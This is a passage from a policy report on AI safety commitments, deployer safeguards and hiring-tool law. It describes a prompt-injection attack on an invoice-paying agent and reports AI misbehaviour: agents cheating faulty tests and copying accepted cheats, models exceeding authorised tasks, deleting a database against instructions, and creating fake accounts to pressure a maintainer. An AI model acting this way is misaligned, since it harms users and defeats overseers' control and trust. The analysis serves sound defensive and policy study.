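The companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. A developer that wants customers will describe what its models can do anyway, and joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute was enough to earn the point for taking part in a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Ease doesn't explain every score, though, since teaching the public about AI is fairly easy and no company earned that point.

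Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The 22.9% given in the results section is impossible with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model and can try to remove its safeguards, so much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so other companies could probably reveal more.

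### What the scores can and cannot establish

The companies promised to publish evidence only in the sixth commitment. A company that protects its model weights well but does not disclose this therefore gets the same score of zero as one that leaves them exposed.

Other scores are probably too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Companies whose models produce no audio or images got full marks for labelling such content. Palantir, for example, satisfied 11 indicators, including seven that at least 14 companies satisfied. Four of those seven concerned labelling, which hardly applied to Palantir.

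Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether the pledge changed what they did. OpenAI, for example, had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show which actions they would not have taken without it.

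The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. At most 3.3 percentage points of this gap come from the scoring itself, because membership largely decided who earned the point for sharing information about risks. The gap may also reflect size, since the members are large or well-funded companies that can pay people to test models and write safety documents. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Apple and Nvidia are among the largest companies in the world and scored 13.3% and 50.0%. How much a company's business depends on building frontier models, the most capable ones, may matter more.

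Early signatories also did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the evidence deadline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge followed the usual pattern of voluntary rules, in which those with the least to change join first.

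Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, or 24%, largely because it was unclear what a promise such as "protecting children" required. Companies also judged themselves more leniently than the scorers did. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the fourth commitment, but Wang and colleagues found no statement that the bounty covered its AI systems. If two careful readers often can't agree on whether a company has kept its word, a newspaper will struggle to shame the company for breaking it. In the inequality B + pS ≥ c, vague wording lowers p even when all the facts are public.

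### The Joint Commitment of 2026

The US government sought new promises in 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

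The accord has four layers, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight:

1. The company adopts controls that track a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
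2. Staff inside the company monitor the models and have enough authority to act.
3. An independent auditor assesses the company.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews reports on how well the controls are working.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

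A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now oversees the accord. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. That incident prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility.

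The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for the technical controls | December 2026 |
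| Basic in-house standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. On 1 January a reporter can ask Meta for the name of its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be news. But only the roadmap is necessarily public. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting. As Stan pointed out, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

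The companies' "minimum internal standards" could also be weak, and an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules may then approve it anyway. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has proposed audits that would begin with roughly this check. The check is still worth doing because it would catch a company that skips its own tests. But even assessors using an outside standard missed the flaw at Heartland, the card processor.

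In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed another pledge, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Its ten principles for "responsible development" grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. As pledges accumulate, it gets harder to track who promised what. Anthropic publishes a page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same.

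### Supporters and critics of the accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for this view. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 commitments, acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries. This flexibility is valuable while nobody knows the best way to test a frontier model, since a statute could require a method that is out of date within a year.

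In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

Wheeler's objection is hard to answer by appealing to flexibility. Companies may need freedom to choose how they test a model, but that doesn't mean they should also set the pass mark and decide whether anyone sees the result. A law could require an outside audit and a public summary while letting companies choose the testing method.

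Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That looks unlikely, since Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. Developers have more to fear from existing laws. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If such claims succeed, developers will have a stronger reason to test their models, whether or not they have signed a pledge.

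Several developers want more than voluntary pledges. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic favours a new agency with the power to block a dangerous release, and OpenAI wants every state AI law to require independent audits. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry standards body. These requests may not be purely public-spirited, since large companies may like rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Meta rejects government review before release, and its main policy statement does not mention external audits, although it has now promised to hire an auditor. A promise that a company would not have made alone is a better test of the accord than one from a company that already wanted audits.

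### A release that OpenAI stopped

The day before the White House meeting, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

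No law required OpenAI to hold the model back. A developer that cancels a nearly finished product gives up revenue and lets competitors get ahead, so OpenAI followed the standard at least once when doing so was expensive. This is stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues' scores, which are based on companies' documents rather than their decisions.

OpenAI had other reasons to stop, however. Businesses are unlikely to pay for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and the company was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach. The delay was also fairly short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, so outsiders cannot tell how many earlier models would have failed if a stricter developer had assessed them.

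However, The New York Times, as Duball relates, reported on emails in which OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. It also reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. A self-imposed standard can evidently stop a release, but whether it does may depend on who makes the decision and how recently something went wrong.

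### When competitors promise together

A developer that delays a release alone loses more than it would if its rivals waited too. Suppose an extra month of testing brings the developer a benefit of 20 and avoids an expected sanction of 10, for a total gain of 30. If its rivals don't delay, it loses 60 in business to them, so the delay isn't worthwhile. If they all wait, customers have no rival release to switch to and each developer loses only 15, so each is willing to test for longer. A joint promise can therefore secure longer testing when separate promises can't, provided each developer believes the others will keep it.

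Competition law makes such a promise risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

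The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement, and several executives voicing similar opinions in public may not amount to one. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and American law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. A company lawyer would have good reason to advise against any meeting where rivals discuss release dates.

A good motive is not a reliable defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers' society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Government approval may not help. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices on the grounds that officials had known about it and gone along with it.

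Antitrust rules protect customers from companies that present a cartel as a safety measure, and subscribers have an interest in getting better models sooner. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use such guidance to clarify which promises developers can make without legal risk. A promise to hire an auditor, for instance, restricts competition far less than an agreement to postpone a product, and the four points of the Joint Commitment do not include a slowdown. A law that made every developer wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following the law, not an agreement with one another.

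Deployers could face the same difficulty. A hospital association can publish advice on what safeguards an AI agent needs, but if its members agree to buy only from developers that provide those safeguards, a developer that loses sales could accuse the hospitals of an illegal boycott.

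## Safety practices among organisations that deploy AI agents

A property company that lets an AI agent answer its email will probably never sign a White House pledge, and no reporter will ask who audits it, but it can get plenty of free advice. In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance for organisations that use agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

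### One email and seven safeguards

Suppose the property company's agent reads incoming email, matches invoices to repair jobs and pays contractors. An email arrives that looks like a plumber's ordinary bill but contains text, which a person would not notice, telling the agent that the plumber has a new bank account. This attack is called prompt injection. The model receives the company's instructions and the email as one run of text. Developers train it to obey the instructions and only read the email, but the training sometimes fails. Agents have no defence as reliable as parameterised queries are for databases, because the model has to interpret the email to do its job and should act on some of the requests in it, such as a tenant's request for a repair.

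The sender doesn't need a password, because the agent already has the company's access. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy". Seven commonly recommended practices limit the damage if it obeys the email:

1. The company keeps the agent's permissions to a minimum. An agent that cannot edit bank details or pay a new account can't redirect the plumber's money, whatever the email says. The system should check permissions at every action, because a permission granted once at start-up can outlast the reason for it.
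2. It runs the agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, from which the agent can reach the inbox and the invoices but not the rest of the network. A hijacked agent then can't download malware or copy tenants' records to a stranger's server.
3. A member of staff approves any action that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a new account. The employee needs to see the original invoice and the old account number, since a hijacked agent may write a misleading summary.
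4. The company logs what the agent reads and does. A log won't stop the first false payment, but it helps staff find the email responsible and any other payments affected. The agent must not be able to alter the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an update agent to "clean up the firewall logs" while it installs a patch, and the agent deletes them.
5. It introduces the agent in stages, perhaps starting with one building and with drafts that staff send themselves, so that early mistakes affect few people.
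6. It tests the agent in context, by sending fake invoices with hidden instructions to a copy of its own system. The model's developer can't run this test because it doesn't know the company's payment rules.
7. It writes an incident plan that names who can switch the agent off, cancel its access keys and call the bank. One false payment is then less likely to become forty.

Several safeguards together are much stronger than one, but less so than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a hidden instruction in an email fools the agent once in 100 attempts and an employee misses one false payment in ten, the combined failure rate should be one in 1,000, provided the two failures are independent. If the employee relies on the agent's own summary, the same email can fool both.

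Taken literally, the agencies' advice would keep this agent away from payments. It would probably also rule out the assistant that Starling, a regulated bank, had already launched two months earlier.

### How the advice reaches deployers

Engineers learn much of their safety practice from one another. OWASP, whose older list of web security risks helped make SQL injection notorious, now has a Top 10 for agents that includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. More than a hundred people contributed to OWASP's work on agents, many of them from organisations that deploy AI, according to *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security practitioner. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, recommended in 2025 that organisations monitor agents as they work, most closely when an action has high stakes or is hard to reverse.

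Other documents are written for managers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company could still give a particular agent too much access.

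The advice is also changing quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August 2026 it issued interim advice, with formal guidance still to come, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, according to the magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the centre as saying that an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

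Customers can require suppliers to follow such advice, as the card networks did with secure coding. The best evidence concerns ordinary cyber security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It found that 41% of large businesses required suppliers to hold a security certificate or meet a standard, up from 21% a year earlier, though only 155 large businesses took part. Among businesses of all sizes, the share was 11%. One small technology company was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, purely because clients had asked for it. But a medium-sized company bought a new customer database even after telling the supplier that the product lacked multi-factor login.

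Insurers can apply similar pressure. A charity told the same researchers that cover would be prohibitively expensive without at least Cyber Essentials certification. But some insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask about an agent's permissions. The deployer then bears the whole loss, which gives it more reason to limit the agent if it knows about the exclusion.

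Some deployers have legal duties, notably in New York and the European Union, but most of the practices above are voluntary for most organisations.

### Policies and working controls

The most quoted adoption figure comes from IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), in which 77% of respondents answered yes to the question "Is your organization currently working on AI governance?" Among organisations already using AI, the share was close to 90%. IAPP is an association of privacy professionals that also offers a qualification in AI governance, and Credo AI sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered the survey in spring 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

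An organisation that says it is "working on" AI governance could be a bank that tests every agent or a retailer that has held one meeting. The report's case studies suggest that companies often have a written policy but no dedicated staff until they decide that AI is central to their strategy. 61% of respondents mentioned a lack of tangible metrics when asked what made it hard to report on AI governance. The survey probably overstates how much the average organisation does, because people who work in governance are more likely to answer it. IAPP sent its next survey to its own members, according to its *Organizational Digital Governance Report*.

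Two later surveys asked more specific questions. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals (ISACA, 2026; ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Of the three surveys, only the British one was designed to represent a whole country's businesses.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
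| Their organisation is working on AI governance | IAPP and Credo AI | 77% |
| It has a formal, comprehensive AI policy | ISACA | 38% |
| Humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution | ISACA | 36% |
| It could halt an AI system within 60 minutes of a security incident | ISACA | 32% |
| It has security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI | UK government | 24% |

The samples differ too much to compare figures across rows. Figures within ISACA's poll can be compared, though, and they show that policies are clearly more common than controls. Another 30% of respondents had a limited policy, so about two-thirds had some written policy. The share with a comprehensive policy had risen by ten percentage points in a year. But 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for doing so. These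 organisations may well have a way to halt their systems, but they may lose valuable time looking for it if their auditors and security staff don't know about it.

The figure for human approval is harder to interpret. Most guidance recommends requiring approval for irreversible actions, not for most actions. A company whose agent sorts thousands of emails without approval but waits for permission before each payment would be following that guidance, yet would not be counted in the 36%. ISACA's other results are more worrying. Some 11% of respondents said that humans intervene only when alerted to a problem, and 20% did not know how anyone oversees AI decisions in their organisation.

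In Britain, 24% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it had security practices for it. This group made up 31% of all businesses, but only 21% of all businesses had adopted any AI tools. Even if every business with security practices for AI was already a user, only about 35% of users would have them (0.24 × 31 / 21). Another 38% of the wider group planned to introduce such practices within a year, and 31% had no plans. The question covered "practices or processes", so some of the 24% may have only a document.

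Companies that sell audits and security products publish more dramatic numbers. In a survey of more than 500 American business leaders by Schellman (2026), an auditing firm, 74% said their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 27% called their AI governance fully mature. Kiteworks' *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Policy Controls* reports that 60% of organisations can't quickly stop a misbehaving agent. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, 21.1% of organisations could not account for agents that staff were using without permission. Schellman, Kiteworks and AvePoint all gain if readers feel unprepared, so these figures deserve little weight. The last figure still points to a real difficulty, because an organisation can't restrict an agent it doesn't know it has.

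All these numbers come from people describing their own employers. Nobody has checked deployers' agents from outside the way Copper Horse checked device makers' disclosure policies.

### When nothing goes wrong

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal failed in one of its rocket boosters. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had gradually come to accept the damage because those shuttles had returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

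The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied her idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red in 2025. A company lets an agent act on text from strangers, or skips human review, and nothing bad happens. It does so again, and eventually the practice becomes routine. Rehberger argued that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, in a post with the same title). Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

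Suppose the property company stops checking payments, and its agent then handles 300 invoices without a mistake. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the clean results don't comfortably rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 100 false payments a year at 10,000 invoices. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats failures as random, when an attacker may just not have noticed the company yet.

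A professional norm can spread this mistake. In Granovetter's threshold model, people do something once enough others have done it, and this applies to dropping a safeguard as well as to adopting one. If most competitors let their agents run without approval, a manager who requires it looks slow.

There is some evidence that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. That may be a reasonable change as they understand the tool better, and Rehberger's argument applies only where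 people reduce their oversight without replacing it.

Documented incidents are also mixed evidence. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating its agent's development databases from the live ones. Unlike at NASA, a visible failure quickly led to a safer design. But the customer was a well-known investor who described the episode publicly as it happened. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* mentions further problems that the security firm HiddenLayer learned about under confidentiality agreements and that the affected organisations did not want to publish. Other deployers can't learn from those problems, so they will take longer to realise that they have avoided similar ones by luck rather than skill.

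Experts can also fail to isolate the agents they test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. An isolated environment would have prevented the model from reaching the project.

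### Safer defaults or more careful people

One reply to Rehberger is that people will always tire of checking, so suppliers of agents should make the safe setup the default. The history of secure coding supports this view, because frameworks succeeded where training fell short.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. People who approve requests that often may stop reading them. In October 2025 the company added a sandbox in which the agent can work on chosen files and contact only approved websites without asking each time. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced permission requests by 84%, so users could give each remaining request more thought. In March 2026 Anthropic also introduced an optional mode in which a second AI model decides which actions to block, instead of asking the user.

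Both changes mean that people approve fewer actions, which superficially resembles the drift that Rehberger described. The sandbox differs from that drift because it puts a fixed limit on what the agent can reach. A second model is a weaker substitute for human approval because it can also misjudge unfamiliar text. Whether a more permissive default is a lapse depends on what replaced the approval, and most deployers will have to rely on the supplier's account of how well the replacement works.

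*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, supports the opposite view. It says that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in the AI Security Institute's test, and that human vigilance is considered more crucial than technical barriers when agents are more capable. A capable agent may find a way around a barrier that its designers thought complete, and a person may notice behaviour that the rules don't cover.

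For an ordinary deployer, defaults are still likely to do more. The property company has no security team, and its staff are busy with tenants. A supplier that ships agents without the power to change bank details protects thousands of such companies at once. But a supplier that wants its agent to seem effortless can give thousands of customers a dangerous setting just as quickly. A default also can't account for a tenant who is hiding from a violent former partner and whose address nobody should email out. The company's staff have to know about her situation and restrict the agent accordingly.

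### Agents that copied a forbidden shortcut

Agents increasingly read one another's work, so a bad habit can also spread without any person adopting it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

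In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the file contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that had been accepted.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. When an honest teammate gave a warning before the cheat was labelled, 20% of agents cheated, but when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

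Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, much as people follow what their group approves, and that the file also supplied a method, since every honest solution failed and the cheat was the only code that passed. Both probably contributed. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the file labelled it accepted, which suggests that the label acted as permission, but many copied it even when the file labelled it rejected.

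The practical advice is to accept work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see, and to get warnings to the team before the work is accepted. The choice of model may matter just as much. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so the rates may be quite different for agents that do other work, such as handling invoices.

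The experiments involved no people, so they can't show that human deployers copy one another's unsafe practices. The agents' habit was also much less durable than an organisation's culture. NASA, for example, tolerated damaged seals for years despite staff turnover. In the experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

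### Agents told what others expect

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, came closer to this report's question by comparing norms with a government rule. They had twelve AI models each act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. They counted a model as compliant if it chose a certified supplier.

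The researchers then varied the background information. In these versions nobody mentioned a fine:

| What the assistant was told | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers | 94% |
| The local business press had named such companies | 92% |
| Competitors had begun to require certified suppliers | 80% |
| The state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases | 69% |
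| Nothing about certification | 0–8% |

Weak wording put the regulation at a disadvantage in this comparison, where norms appeared more effective. The message mentioned only that a regulation covered purchases from uncertified suppliers and that the legal department "wanted us to be aware". When the message stated that the regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of cases. The average was about 98%, higher than for any of the norms. The messages about norms also included hints from the employer, such as the public relations department's request, in the press version, that staff be thoughtful about the issue.

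It is also unclear what the 94% measures. Okamoto and colleagues say in one place that the norms replaced the regulation, but they describe assembling the prompts with the norm first and the regulation after it. If the prompts contained both, the experiment shows that a norm strengthens a vaguely worded law, not that a norm outperforms one.

Mentioning a weak penalty sometimes lowered compliance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the firmly worded rule when nobody mentioned a fine, but only 34% of the time when told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The researchers put the expected fine at about $480, far less than the $2,400 saved by choosing the cheapest supplier, and the model apparently treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Deployers should therefore state a legal duty to their agents as a command and leave out the odds of getting caught. Even then,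 agents may not comply under time pressure. With a softly worded rule and a small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when an employee said the order was urgent.

Neither experiment is evidence that community pressure or industry norms would improve human deployers' behaviour more than an unenforced law would. A sentence about angry neighbours in a prompt is close to an instruction, and the assistant loses nothing by following it. A purchasing manager who reads the same sentence has to find the extra $2,400 in a real budget, and can wait to see whether the neighbours are still angry next month.

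## Laws that bind deployers in New York and the European Union

If norms replaced regulation of deployers today, they would replace laws like New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's AI Act. Local Law 144 covers AI hiring tools and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers have had to follow it since July 2023, but the city hardly enforced it for the first two years. It places the duties on the employer that uses the software, although an outside supplier usually built the software and holds the data an auditor needs. The AI Act places wider duties on deployers, but most of them will not apply until December 2027.

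### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say that this happens when an employer does one of three things:

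1. relies on the software's output alone
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds

An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026). Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasts a year could cost up to $547,500.

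The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply for a job, and the tool passes 60 of the women and 120 of the men to the next round. The selection rates are 30% and 40%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate:

impact ratio for women = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If the tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

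American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. In the example, the tool would have had to pass 64 women to reach 0.8. A ratio of 0.75 may reflect a difference in experience between the groups rather than discrimination, and a tool with a ratio of 0.85 may still discriminate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

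The audit required by Local Law 144 also does not cover age or disability. It would not, for example, have measured age bias in the software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over the software's automatic rejection of older applicants.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

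Only 267 of the 391 employers had jobs open in the city at the time, but the results for that group were similar, with 14 reports and 12 notices. The researchers had deliberately included employers already known to have published a report, which probably raised the number of reports found. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

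The students found no report for about 95% of these employers, but that doesn't show that those employers broke the law. Some of them might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted a report somewhere the students missed. Others might have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, a decision nobody has to approve.

Suppose two banks use the same software to score CVs. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test. The law applies because the score has the most weight. The second bases 30% on the score and 35% on each of the others, so the law doesn't apply. A candidate gets the same score at both banks, but only the first has to commission an audit. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell which bank the law covers.

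Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long statement that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

### Audits that stay in the drawer

The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many tools on the market, and possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not find out why.

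Employers have a reason to hide bad audit results, because a job applicant's lawyer could use them in a discrimination case. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.7, and posting it would add $50,000 to the employer's expected legal costs. Withholding it for a year could bring a fine of up to $547,500, but with a 1% chance of that fine, the expected loss is only $5,475. Posting is cheaper only if the chance of a fine exceeds about 9%. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has little to fear from posting, so the public mostly sees good results.

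Small groups are missing because the rules let employers leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exception is statistically sensible, since a selection rate based on a handful of people is unreliable. If nine members of a group apply and one gets through, the rate is 11%, and a second success doubles it. But employers used the exception to omit 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

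### The comptroller checks the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

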